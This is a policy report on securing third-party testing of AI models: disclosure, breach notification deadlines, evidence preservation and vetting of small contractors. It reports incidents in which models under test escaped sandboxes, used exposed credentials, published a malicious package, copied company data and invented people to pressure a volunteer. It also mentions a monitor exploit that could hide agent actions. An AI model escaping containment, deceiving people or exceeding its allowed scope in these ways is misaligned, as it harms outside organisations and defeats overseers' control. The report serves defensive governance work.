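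In this case, a careful contractor would publish the two rates and withhold the passage, which is probably right. Deciding when to publish is harder. Before launch, the public can't use the model, so a warning gives attackers little immediate help and gives customers time to ask questions. If the developer launches without a fix, attackers can learn from the same warning that a working bypass exists. The contractor may not know whether a fix is coming unless the developer tells it.

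#### A neutral reviewer

Someone with no stake in the launch could read the full finding and decide which redactions the hazard justifies. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar role for a government AI institute, as an independent party that sees what a public report omits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside auditors with secure access to companies' non-public information. Such auditors could also check a developer's claim that information must stay secret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with national institutes.

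A reviewer could handle the opening passage well. It could rerun a sample of the questions, confirm the two rates, agree that the passage must stay secret, and sign a statement saying so. If it thought even the rates would help attackers, it could instead confirm publicly only that the contractor had found a serious weakness and whether the developer had fixed it.

Using a reviewer causes delay, creates another copy of the passage, and raises doubts about the reviewer's independence. A government institute that depends on developers for voluntary access may not want to offend them, and a private reviewer needs someone to pay it. A reviewer is also no help if the contractor's agreement forbids sending the finding to one.

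The best arrangement would probably combine all three. The contractor would write the report, and the developer would have a fixed time to mark trade secrets and argue for redacting hazardous details. A reviewer named in the agreement before testing began would settle any disagreement, perhaps within ten calendar days. In the example, this would fit into the two weeks before launch if the developer responded within a day or two. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the contractor could publish the refusal rates and withhold the passage.

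## Reporting a breach or a containment failure

Delay adds to the damage once someone has stolen a key or a model has reached a real company's systems, whereas a decision about what to publish can wait a few days. Only the developer can cancel the key, and the affected company may not know that anything has happened. Before testing starts, the contractor and the developer therefore need to agree which events require a notice, who receives it and how quickly.

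### What should trigger a notice

An agreement should list the triggers, so that a tester who finds a problem late on a Friday does not have to argue about whether it counts. The list needs at least five entries:

- **Lost credentials.** A tester loses a laptop or a security key, or finds a token in a file that other people could open.
- **A misdirected transcript.** A tester sends a transcript to the wrong address or saves it in a shared folder. The contractor should report this even if the recipient promises to delete the file, because the developer may know of something sensitive in it that the contractor missed.
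- **A leaked finding.** A journalist asks about an unpublished result, or a way past the safeguards turns up on a public forum soon after a tester discovered it.
- **Unexplained use of an account.** The records show requests at 3 a.m. from a city where the contractor has no staff, or the account of someone who left last month is still active.
- **A model acting outside the test.** A run contacts any system outside the agreed scope, whether or not it does damage.

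Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials and leftover access as "cross-cutting" risks because they make the other risks worse. That is a good reason to give them the shortest reporting deadline, perhaps an hour, since the developer can remove most of the danger by cancelling a key.

The duty to report should begin when someone reasonably suspects a breach, because neither the contractor nor the developer can usually prove one alone. For example, the contractor may know that none of its testers was working when an account was used at 3 a.m., but only the developer has the server records of what the account did. A deadline that started at proof would also give the contractor a reason to investigate slowly. Hurel and colleagues base their controls partly on the established principle of "assume breach", which means planning as though an attacker had already got in.

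Reporting suspicions produces false alarms. If one suspicious login in ten turns out to be a theft, a contractor that reports them all will raise nine false alarms for each real one. Each false alarm might take an hour of staff time and require a new key, whereas waiting for proof could give a thief a week with a helpful-only model. To keep the developer's staff from tiring of warnings, the agreement can distinguish a quick call to have an account checked from a formal notice that involves lawyers and managers.

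### Who tells whom

The contractor tells the developer, and the developer decides whether it must tell a regulator. The contractor's duty to report comes mainly from its agreement with the developer. But the GDPR also requires a contractor that processes personal data for a developer to report a personal-data breach to the developer without undue delay.

If a fault lies in a test environment that several of a contractor's clients use, the contractor needs to notify each of them, even if it has found damage in only one client's runs. It can describe the fault without naming the other clients.

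Someone also has to warn the outsiders whose systems the model entered. Anthropic did this itself for the incidents in Irregular's environment. In OpenAI's case it is less clear who sent the warnings. OpenAI reports only that the affected parties received them, and Irregular says it made sure that they did. An agreement should name one company to send the warnings and let the other send them if none has gone out within, say, 24 hours. It should also exempt these warnings from confidentiality, because a contractor could otherwise break the agreement by telling a company that a secret model had attacked it.

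The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and testing vendors require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach their own. This helps a developer's customers but not bystanders who have no such agreement, such as the owner of a website that happens to share a name with a fictional target.

### The legal deadlines

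California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York allows 72 hours under amendments introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the same wording from the final law. Illinois also allows 72 hours under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

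The EU Code sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025) and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | Start date |
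|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer that signed, to the EU's AI Office | Becoming aware of a serious incident that its model caused, or that it reasonably suspects its model caused | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; up to 15 for other serious harm | August 2025; the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
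| New York RAISE Act | Developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2028 |
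| GDPR, controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data) | Controller, to a data-protection authority | Becoming aware of a personal-data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | May 2018 |
| GDPR, processor | Processor, to the controller | Becoming aware of a personal-data breach | Without undue delay | May 2018 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the Illinois start date, which is not in the Act's section on incident reports.

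Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) marks the difference between 15 days and 72 hours as one of the main contrasts between California and New York. For testing contractors, the definition of an incident matters more than the number of days. The three state laws share a definition of "critical safety incident", which covers only four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
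- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

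These state laws would not normally require a report of a stolen key, a misdirected transcript or a leaked jailbreak. Even if a thief copied a leading model's weights from a contractor's server, none of them would require a report until someone suffered harm. The EU Code is broader and can require a report of a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

An unreleased model can still fall under the state laws, because their definition of a frontier model depends on the computing power used in training. The laws also require every frontier developer to report incidents, even one too small to have to publish a safety framework.

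A developer may need the contractor's help long after the first report. Signatories to the EU Code must send updates every four weeks until they resolve an incident, then a final report within 60 days, according to the Future of Life Institute. The contractor's duty to cooperate should therefore continue after the testing agreement ends.

### What happens when the contractor is slow

Suppose a model under test escapes the developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The contractor realises this on 1 March but doesn't tell the developer until 9 March. In the table, every law is in force and the incident qualifies under each AI law. In the GDPR row, the contractor was also processing personal data for the developer, and the incident exposed it.

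| Rule | Deadline if the clock starts when the developer hears | Deadline if the contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code (critical infrastructure) | 11 March | 3 March |
| California SB 53 | 24 March | 16 March |
| New York RAISE Act | 12 March | 4 March |
| Illinois SB 315 | 12 March | 4 March |
| GDPR, developer as controller | 12 March | 4 March |

The middle column is the more natural reading of all five rules. Under it, the delay does not harm the developer, but regulators learn of the death eight days later than they could have. For the GDPR, European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that a controller normally becomes aware of a breach when its processor tells it.

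The AI laws do not specify whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's. Under general legal principles, an agent's knowledge sometimes counts as that of the company it acts for. A testing contractor usually works independently, which weakens the case for treating its knowledge as the developer's, but a developer would still not want to litigate the question. If the court ruled against it, the developer would already have missed every deadline except California's by the day it learned of the incident.

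A vague early warning followed by silence may start the developer's reporting deadline before it has the evidence. Suppose the contractor writes on 1 March that a model seems to have shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient has died, but doesn't send the logs until 6 March. In New York and Illinois, that message might support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, in which case the developer would have to report by 4 March without the logs. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 6 March. The state laws make an early report easier because it needs little beyond the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and the developer can amend it later.

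None of these reporting deadlines starts to run until someone notices the incident. Lowenstein Sandler describes logs that no one queries as "archaeology", and a developer or contractor that keeps perfect records but never reads them may not become "aware" of an incident.

### The notices of July and August 2026

The public record shows who notified whom about the incidents at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The dates below come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

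| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed (April) | Anthropic identifies all three (24 July) | 85 to 114 days |
| Anthropic begins its review and finds suspicious transcripts (23 July) | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations (27 July) | 4 days |
| Anthropic identifies the incidents (24 July) | Anthropic sends the same notices (27 July) | 3 days |
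| Anthropic notifies Irregular (27 July) | Irregular notifies OpenAI of a similar incident (29 July) | 2 days |
| AISI's test begins (25 July) | AISI detects the activity (28 July) | 3 days |
| AISI detects the activity and contains it within about an hour (28 July) | AISI notifies OpenAI (3 August) | 6 days |

Anthropic published its account on 30 July, six days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI published on 4 August, six days after hearing from Irregular and one day after hearing from AISI.

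By far the longest delay came before anyone knew there was something to report, so no notice deadline would have shortened it. The break-in that Anthropic added in September had happened in January, at least seven months earlier.

An agreement should require both the developer and the contractor to report problems, because it was the developer, Anthropic, that warned the contractor, Irregular, about Irregular's own environment. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on Thursday 23 July but, by its own account, did not notify Irregular until the following Monday. A requirement to report within one day of suspecting a problem would have meant warning Irregular by Friday. Irregular could then have checked the environment before the weekend, which mattered because other developers' models had used it too.

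A notice may also fail to reach anyone. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic also alerted the team behind PyPI, the public code library where Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. Anthropic's account does not mention notifying the owners of systems that ran the package, other than the security company. If a company doesn't reply, the sender can contact its hosting provider or a national computer-emergency team.

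AISI's six-day wait before telling OpenAI is harder to judge. AISI had already stopped the activity and had to sort authorised from unauthorised actions in the logs. But OpenAI's model had registered accounts with outside internet services. A short warning on 28 July would have let OpenAI look for similar behaviour in its own tests almost a week sooner.

#### Would the deadlines have applied?

The dates below show when a report would have been due if each rule had covered the incidents.

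| Rule | Anthropic, aware on 24 July | OpenAI, told by Irregular on 29 July | OpenAI, told by AISI on 3 August | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 5 days | 29 July | 3 August | 8 August | Possibly, if the incidents were serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California SB 53, 15 days | 8 August | 13 August | 18 August | Almost certainly not: no known deaths, injuries or damage on the required scale |
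| New York RAISE Act, 72 hours | 27 July | 1 August | 6 August | No: not yet in force, and the definition is the same as California's |
| Illinois SB 315, 72 hours | 27 July | 1 August | 6 August | No, for the same reasons |

Under the New York and Illinois wording, Anthropic's suspicious transcripts might have supported a reasonable belief on 23 July that an incident had occurred, which would make its report due on 26 July. The deception part of the state definition would not have covered the AISI case, because it requires a model to deceive its developer, and Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software volunteer.

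The EU Code is the only AI rule in the table that might have required a report. Opus 4.7's access to a company's live data could count as a serious breach, though a developer might dispute that it was serious. The Commission's enforcement powers also began only on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI heard from AISI the next day, but its model's two actions there had caused no known harm. Neither company's public account mentions a report to the AI Office, but either may have sent one, since such reports need not be public.

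If the user data that Opus 4.7 copied included personal data covered by the GDPR, the company the model attacked would have had 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to report it. If it learned of the breach on 27 July, its report would have been due on 30 July. According to a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing, operators of essential services and some digital providers in the UK have a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that significantly disrupt their services.

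A victim may also notice an attack without knowing who is behind it. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the July attack to its own testing, roughly a week after OpenAI's agents got out. The firm writes that the victims in both companies' cases did not identify the activity themselves, but Hugging Face did notice the attack, though not who was responsible for it.

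### What the first notice should contain

A first notice should be short enough to write in half an hour. In the hypothetical example below, a contractor discovers on a Tuesday morning that a model has entered a real company's server.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Contact | The name and number of a person who will answer day or night |
| Times | First outside connection on Monday at 22:14 UTC; a tester noticed on Tuesday at 07:50 UTC |
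| Known facts | The model logged in to a real company's web server |
| Suspicions | It may have copied a table of customer records |
| Unknowns | Whether earlier runs did the same |
| Model and access | Model version, account name, run number and which safeguards were off |
| Who is affected | The company's name and web address |
| Action so far | The contractor stopped the run at 07:58 and isolated the machine |
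| Help needed | Cancel two tokens; keep all server records for the account |
| Others told | Nobody yet; another client uses the same environment and will receive a warning today |
| Next update | Tuesday at 14:00 UTC, even if there is no news |

The notice should separate facts, suspicions and unknowns, which helps the developer's lawyers judge whether the developer has enough information for a reasonable belief. It should leave out passwords, stolen data and hazardous outputs, because it may pass through many inboxes. If the attacker may be reading the contractor's email, the contractor should phone the developer instead.

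A contractor can report an incident before it knows the root cause. An agreement could copy the staged system in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Manufacturers must give an early warning of a severe incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*.

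To search its own records, an affected company needs the times of the attack, the internet addresses it came from, the accounts the model used and any files the model changed. It doesn't need the name of the unreleased model, so the contractor can warn the company without revealing the developer's plans.

### Preserving the evidence

The contractor should disconnect an affected machine from the network but leave it running until someone has copied its memory, because switching it off can erase evidence. It should also suspend automatic deletion, including any planned destruction of old transcripts. It then needs to save:

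- the full transcript of the run, with the model's reasoning if available
- network records showing every connection, including failed ones
- a copy of the test environment and its settings
- the instructions given to the model and the agreed scope
- records of who held each account and token
- staff messages about the incident

The contractor should also compute a hash of each file and list everyone who has handled it. It should work quickly, because test environments often disappear automatically. At AISI, OpenAI's model made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, and that server disappeared when the test ended. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. That conclusion depends on whatever records AISI kept while the server was running.

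Under zero-data retention, the contractor may hold the only copy of the transcripts. These can also contain a victim's passwords and the contractor's private test questions, so the contractor can't send them in full to everyone involved. Irregular recommends setting up a transcript-sharing framework before an incident occurs. One workable rule would be to give the investigator all the transcripts, the developer those from its own model's runs, and each victim the parts that concern its systems.

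Victims still have to trust the companies that caused the damage, because those companies hold most of the evidence. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's account. Placing a sealed copy of the evidence in escrow on the first day would at least make it possible to show later that nobody had altered or discarded anything.

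### Why a contractor might stay silent

A contractor that reports its own mistake may lose the client. Suppose the chance of this is 20%, and a client that later discovers a cover-up will certainly leave. A contractor that cares only about keeping the contract would then do better to stay silent if it thinks the chance of discovery is below 20%. It might well think so, since the incidents at Irregular went unnoticed for months. If the agreement cut the risk from reporting to 5%, staying silent would be better only if the chance of discovery was below 5%.

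The agreement could bar the developer from ending the contract over an incident that the contractor reported promptly and in good faith, except in cases of gross negligence. A late notice would remain grounds for termination. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA can often avoid a penalty.

The public signs so far are mildly encouraging. Anthropic and OpenAI both thanked Irregular and said they would keep working with it. But neither has said whether it gave Irregular less work afterwards, and companies have reasons to be polite in public about a partner when they share the blame for its mistakes.

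Liability is harder to remove. The injured company may use the contractor's notice as evidence in a lawsuit, and the developer may use it to shift blame to the contractor. New York's law expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and after a testing incident the contractor is an obvious party to blame. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this right as reducing the liability of companies that report.

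The parties can agree that a first notice is not an admission of fault, and that the contractor's liability to the developer will be lower if it reports on time. Such terms don't bind the injured company. Insurance can cover some of that company's claims, and many policies require prompt notice, which gives the contractor a financial reason to report quickly. Fear of publicity is easier to address, since all three states exempt critical-safety-incident reports from their public-records laws.

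Individual testers may also want to report something that their manager would rather hide. CalMatters (2025) reports that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees at companies such as Google and OpenAI who assess the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protections apply to employees who disclose that a developer illegally failed to report an incident. A contractor's staff appear not to be covered, because they work for a different company. The testing agreement could fill some of this gap by letting any tester contact the developer's security team directly and forbidding both companies from punishing anyone who does so in good faith.

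## Whether small firms are the weak point

A direct line to a developer's security team costs a contractor almost nothing. Encrypted storage, staff vetting and live monitoring of long test runs cost much more, and a contractor with a dozen employees may struggle to pay for them. It is therefore tempting to see small testing firms as the weak point in AI security. The argument has four steps:

1. Small firms hold access and material that attackers would value.
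2. They spend less on security than developers do.
3. Each serves several developers, so one failure can affect several companies.
4. An attacker will therefore choose a small contractor over a developer.

The third step has the most evidence behind it and the fourth has the least.

### What an attacker would gain

A criminal who wants help writing malware could use a contractor's key to a helpful-only model. The key would not help a state or a rival company that wants the model's weights, which most contractors never hold. So the first step of the argument is true only for some attackers.

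Outsiders can leak weights if a developer sends them copies, as Meta did with LLaMA. But Hurel and colleagues quote a letter in which two US senators faulted Meta for releasing the model without restricting access to it, which would make the main mistake Meta's.

Some contractors will soon see more of a developer's internal material than they used to. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may consult relevant code, training data, training records and intermediate versions of models. A competitor would probably want these more than ordinary transcripts. Apollo's staff will work within OpenAI, which should keep most of the material off Apollo's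 own computers.

### Whether small firms are less secure

Large AI developers do spend more on security than small testing contractors. In 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, probably more people than many testing contractors employ. It paused most new product features during that work.

A developer has far more to defend than a small contractor. Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. A contractor with 15 laptops and one server can change every password in an afternoon. It would be more useful to compare what each firm spends on security with what it has to protect, but there are no public figures for that.

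Large budgets have not prevented serious failures. The break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal testing, with no contractor involved. OpenAI had considered the test environment highly isolated, but the models got past its download server and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's review also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.

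California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face case was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". This is one side's allegation, and the 80 incidents may differ greatly in seriousness.

In one case, two small nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the security of a large company, OpenAI. Each sent one researcher there in the summer of 2026 to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the nonprofits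 had not verified the fixes.

The best-known failures outside the developers do not clearly involve poor, inexperienced firms either. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government. Surge AI, the data contractor that left Anthropic's fine-tuning guidance in an open folder, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Business Insider reported the exposed folder in July 2025. All three organisations made mistakes that a much smaller one could have avoided at little cost.

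Companies disclose too few incidents for anyone to calculate a breach rate for testing contractors, let alone compare small ones with large ones. General business surveys are a poor substitute. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, 74% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43% of all businesses. These figures don't support the idea that small firms suffer more breaches. But most of the incidents were phishing attempts, which large companies receive more of and are better at noticing, so the survey can't show which firms are easier to break into.

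### When several developers share a contractor

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google had a case too. This is good evidence that a fault at one contractor can affect several developers. It is little evidence that small firms are riskier, since a large contractor with the same clients would have spread the same fault.

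Sharing with more contractors raises the chance that at least one will fail. Suppose each contractor has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year, independent of the others. The 5% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rate. With ten contractors, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The industry as a whole should expect failures even if every firm is fairly careful.

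Suppose four developers each need a tester. They can all hire the same firm, or each can hire a different one. For simplicity, assume that a failure at a firm affects all its clients.

| In one year | One shared contractor | Four separate contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 5% | 18.5% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 5% | 0.0006% |
| Expected number of developers affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

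The expected number is the same because each developer faces a 5% risk either way. Sharing makes failures rarer but larger.

Which arrangement is worse depends on the harm. A criminal who gets one helpful-only model from a leading developer gains little from three more, so the first row matters most and sharing looks better. If the harm is lost trade secrets, each developer's loss adds to the total and the two arrangements are about equal. If the harm is that all testing stops at once while a contractor repairs its systems, the second row matters most and sharing looks much worse.

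The 0.0006% is also too low, because separate firms often use the same cloud services and test software. If a flaw in a common tool had a 1% yearly chance of affecting all four firms, the risk of a simultaneous failure would be about 1,600 times the figure in the table.

Four developers that share a contractor can also jointly pay for better security than any one of them would buy alone. If that cut the contractor's failure rate from 5% to 2%, the expected number of developers affected would fall from 0.2 to 0.08. The contractor can also limit the damage by giving each client separate servers, accounts and keys, so that a thief who steals one key reaches only one developer's model. This separation helps less when staff copy the same mistake into every client's set-up.

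A developer that hires several contractors runs a higher risk that at least one will have a failure. With four assessors at 5% risk each, the chance is 18.5%. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects different assessors to examine different parts of its safety work. If each sees only the part it needs, a failure exposes less, and OpenAI depends less on any one assessor's judgement.

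### Whether an attacker would choose the contractor

Attackers sometimes reach a company through its suppliers. In 2013, thieves broke into the American retailer Target's systems with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and in the Drift thefts of 2025, attackers reached many companies through one chatbot. A small testing firm with access to several developers seems to offer attackers a similar opportunity.

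The recent incidents in AI testing do not clearly show that small firms are the weak point. The models under test caused the incidents at Irregular and AISI, and Surge AI left its folder open by mistake. The Mythos Preview case comes closest, but the vendor's name and size are not public, and the group apparently relied on someone who already had a login.

A rational attacker would consider the value of what each target holds as well as how easy it is to break into. Suppose an attack on a contractor has a 20% chance of success, and an attack on a developer that requires the same resources has a 2% chance. The contractor is the better target unless the developer's material is worth more than ten times as much to the attacker. It could easily be worth that much more to a state that wants the model weights, since the contractor doesn't have them. But for a criminal who wants to use an unrestricted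 model for a few days, the contractor's key may be worth almost as much as anything the developer holds.

That criminal also has easier options, such as removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. A contractor's key becomes attractive when the unreleased model is much more capable than those available for download. A developer deciding how closely to check a contractor should therefore ask what the firm will hold and how many other clients it has, neither of which can be judged well from its number of employees.

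### How developers check a contractor

Hurel and colleagues find that developers have inconsistent security expectations and decide on access case by case. Developers can borrow the methods that other industries use to check suppliers. The costs below are rough estimates for a contractor with about 15 employees, and prices vary widely between countries and providers.

| Check | What it shows | What it can miss | Rough cost to the contractor |
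|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | What the contractor says it does | Anything it gets wrong or leaves out | Several days of staff time per client |
| Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed scheme | Basic protection: firewalls, safe settings, updates, account control and defence against malware | Insider theft, dangerous transcripts, containment | A few hundred pounds a year; from about £1,500 for the "Plus" version, in which an assessor tests the machines |
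| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The firm identifies its security risks and manages them systematically | Systems outside the certificate's stated scope | $15,000 to $50,000 in the first year, plus months of preparation |
| SOC 2 report, by an independent accountant | Type 1: suitable controls existed on one date. Type 2: they also worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | Risks that the chosen controls do not address | $20,000 to $60,000 a year |
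| Penetration test | Whether hired specialists could break in within a set time | Weaknesses they had no time or permission to try | $10,000 to $30,000 per test |
| Audit by the developer | How the contractor really handles that developer's material | Changes after the visit | Several days of staff time; possible exposure of other clients' secrets |

A questionnaire is useful mainly for finding out what to check next. A firm can easily answer yes to "Do you encrypt transcripts?" even if it doesn't, but it would find it harder to fake a list of everyone who opened the restricted folder last month.

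A contractor could hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its office network but not the servers where it runs dangerous tests. The developer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope statement. For SOC 2, the developer should read the full report, because the accountant lists any controls that failed.

None of these checks is designed to find an open connection like the one at Irregular. Penetration testers normally try to get into a system from outside. A contractor that tests AI agents also needs to test whether a model can get out, and there is no widely recognised certificate for that.

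Security costs take up a much larger share of a small firm's budget. Suppose a contractor pays $30,000 for ISO/IEC 27001, $40,000 for SOC 2, $20,000 for a penetration test and $90,000 for a half-time security specialist. The total is $180,000, which is 6% of the budget of a nonprofit that spends $3 million a year, but 30% for a group that spends $600,000.

Developers could reduce the time contractors spend on security questionnaires by accepting the same evidence. If four clients each send a different questionnaire that takes five days to complete, the contractor loses 20 working days a year without becoming any safer. Hurel and colleagues recommend joint security standards, which would let the contractor answer once. Most small contractors probably don't need both ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, since the two overlap heavily.

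### What Anthropic and OpenAI now ask of contractors

Anthropic admitted at the end of August 2026 that its security drive earlier that year had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows itself. They apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber tests with its own software or test environment:

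- *Isolation.* The test environment has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model's API. The keys for that API stay outside the environment, where the model can't take them. The contractor verifies this set-up before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the contractor first decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.
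- *Attempts to escape.* Before the real test, the model looks for weaknesses in the environment's configuration and then actually tries to get out. People supervise closely, the internet stays off, and ideally there is a second sandbox around the first.
- *Solvable tasks.* The contractor confirms that the model can complete the challenge, because agents that face an impossible task often look for other routes.
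- *Scope.* Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network limits. It phrases the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- *Live monitoring.* A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The practices directly address the faults at Irregular. Even the wording of the prompts matters, because if somebody has left the internet connection open, an instruction not to use it still applies, but a statement that there is no connection is false. The escape attempts also cover what an ordinary penetration test misses.

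Some of these practices, such as writing a better prompt, take a small firm almost no time or money. Supervised escape attempts and continuous monitoring require staff time and computing power. Anthropic wants partners to spend a long time on the escape attempts, which will be difficult for a contractor that has two or three days to finish an evaluation. Anthropic has built a program for detecting escapes, and sharing it would save each contractor from building one, but Anthropic did not offer this in its announcement.

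The list also covers only cyber tests, so a contractor could follow all of it and still keep pathogen protocols on an unencrypted laptop. It doesn't specify a certificate or how Anthropic will check that a contractor has kept its commitment. Anthropic plans to refine the practices with its partners and extend them beyond evaluations.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing within weeks. The review would cover how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a run and reporting incidents. These are the right subjects, but it is unclear what the review concluded.

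A document OpenAI published on 22 September covers what outside assessors should examine and on what terms. According to Constantin, it calls for testing whether safeguards withstand attack and how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists principles such as clearly agreed requests, competent and independent assessors, and access in proportion to legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Neither account describes technical requirements like Anthropic's for a contractor's own test environment. The November agreements instead bring assessors into OpenAI, where the company's own controls apply.

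### Ways to protect a small contractor

#### Testing at the developer

A contractor that works on the developer's systems has much less to store and defend. The Straits Times reports that in the summer pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. A break-in at METR's office would therefore not have exposed those devices.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". The pilot shows that it is feasible for two people over three weeks, but not that a developer could host ten contractors at once or that the contractors could afford to send people.

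Hosting tests at the developer also leaves some risks in place, since assessors still remember what they saw. Goodfire plans to use its own analysis software on OpenAI's training runs, so an attacker who compromised that software might gain a route into OpenAI. And if a test involves a model attacking simulated networks, moving it to the developer means relying on the developer's sandbox, and OpenAI's sandbox failed in July.

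#### Shared secure facilities

Several contractors could instead share one protected site with its own servers, guards and security staff. If the site cost $2 million a year and ten contractors split that equally, each would pay $200,000, which is still too much for the smallest. A public grant or a levy on developers could cover part of the cost.

The strongest reason for such a facility is that neither developers nor evaluators would control it. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on confidentiality in outside testing, each has secrets to keep from the other, and current methods are especially poor at protecting the evaluators'. A neutral operator could hold the private test questions and the developer's material separately. But the facility would recreate the risk of sharing, since a failure there could affect every contractor and developer that used it. It would need much stronger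 protection than any of its users has now.

#### Paying for security

Developers could pay for small contractors' certificates, equipment and security staff. At $180,000 per contractor, covering 20 of them would cost $3.6 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. This is the quickest of the four remedies to start because it needs no new building or rules.

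A contractor that relies on a developer for its security budget is less independent, because it has another reason not to upset the developer. A pooled fund would reduce that dependence if several developers paid in and someone else decided on the grants. The fund should also commit the money for two or three years, whatever the contractor reports.

#### Tiered access

A developer can match its security requirements to what the contractor will hold. Hurel and colleagues prefer tailoring protection to each evaluation over imposing blanket restrictions. For example, a contractor testing a nearly finished model with its safeguards on might need only Cyber Essentials and hardware keys. Access to a helpful-only model would also require an outside check of the contractor's storage, and agentic cyber tests would require Anthropic's practices. Work on the model's internals would take place only at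 the developer.

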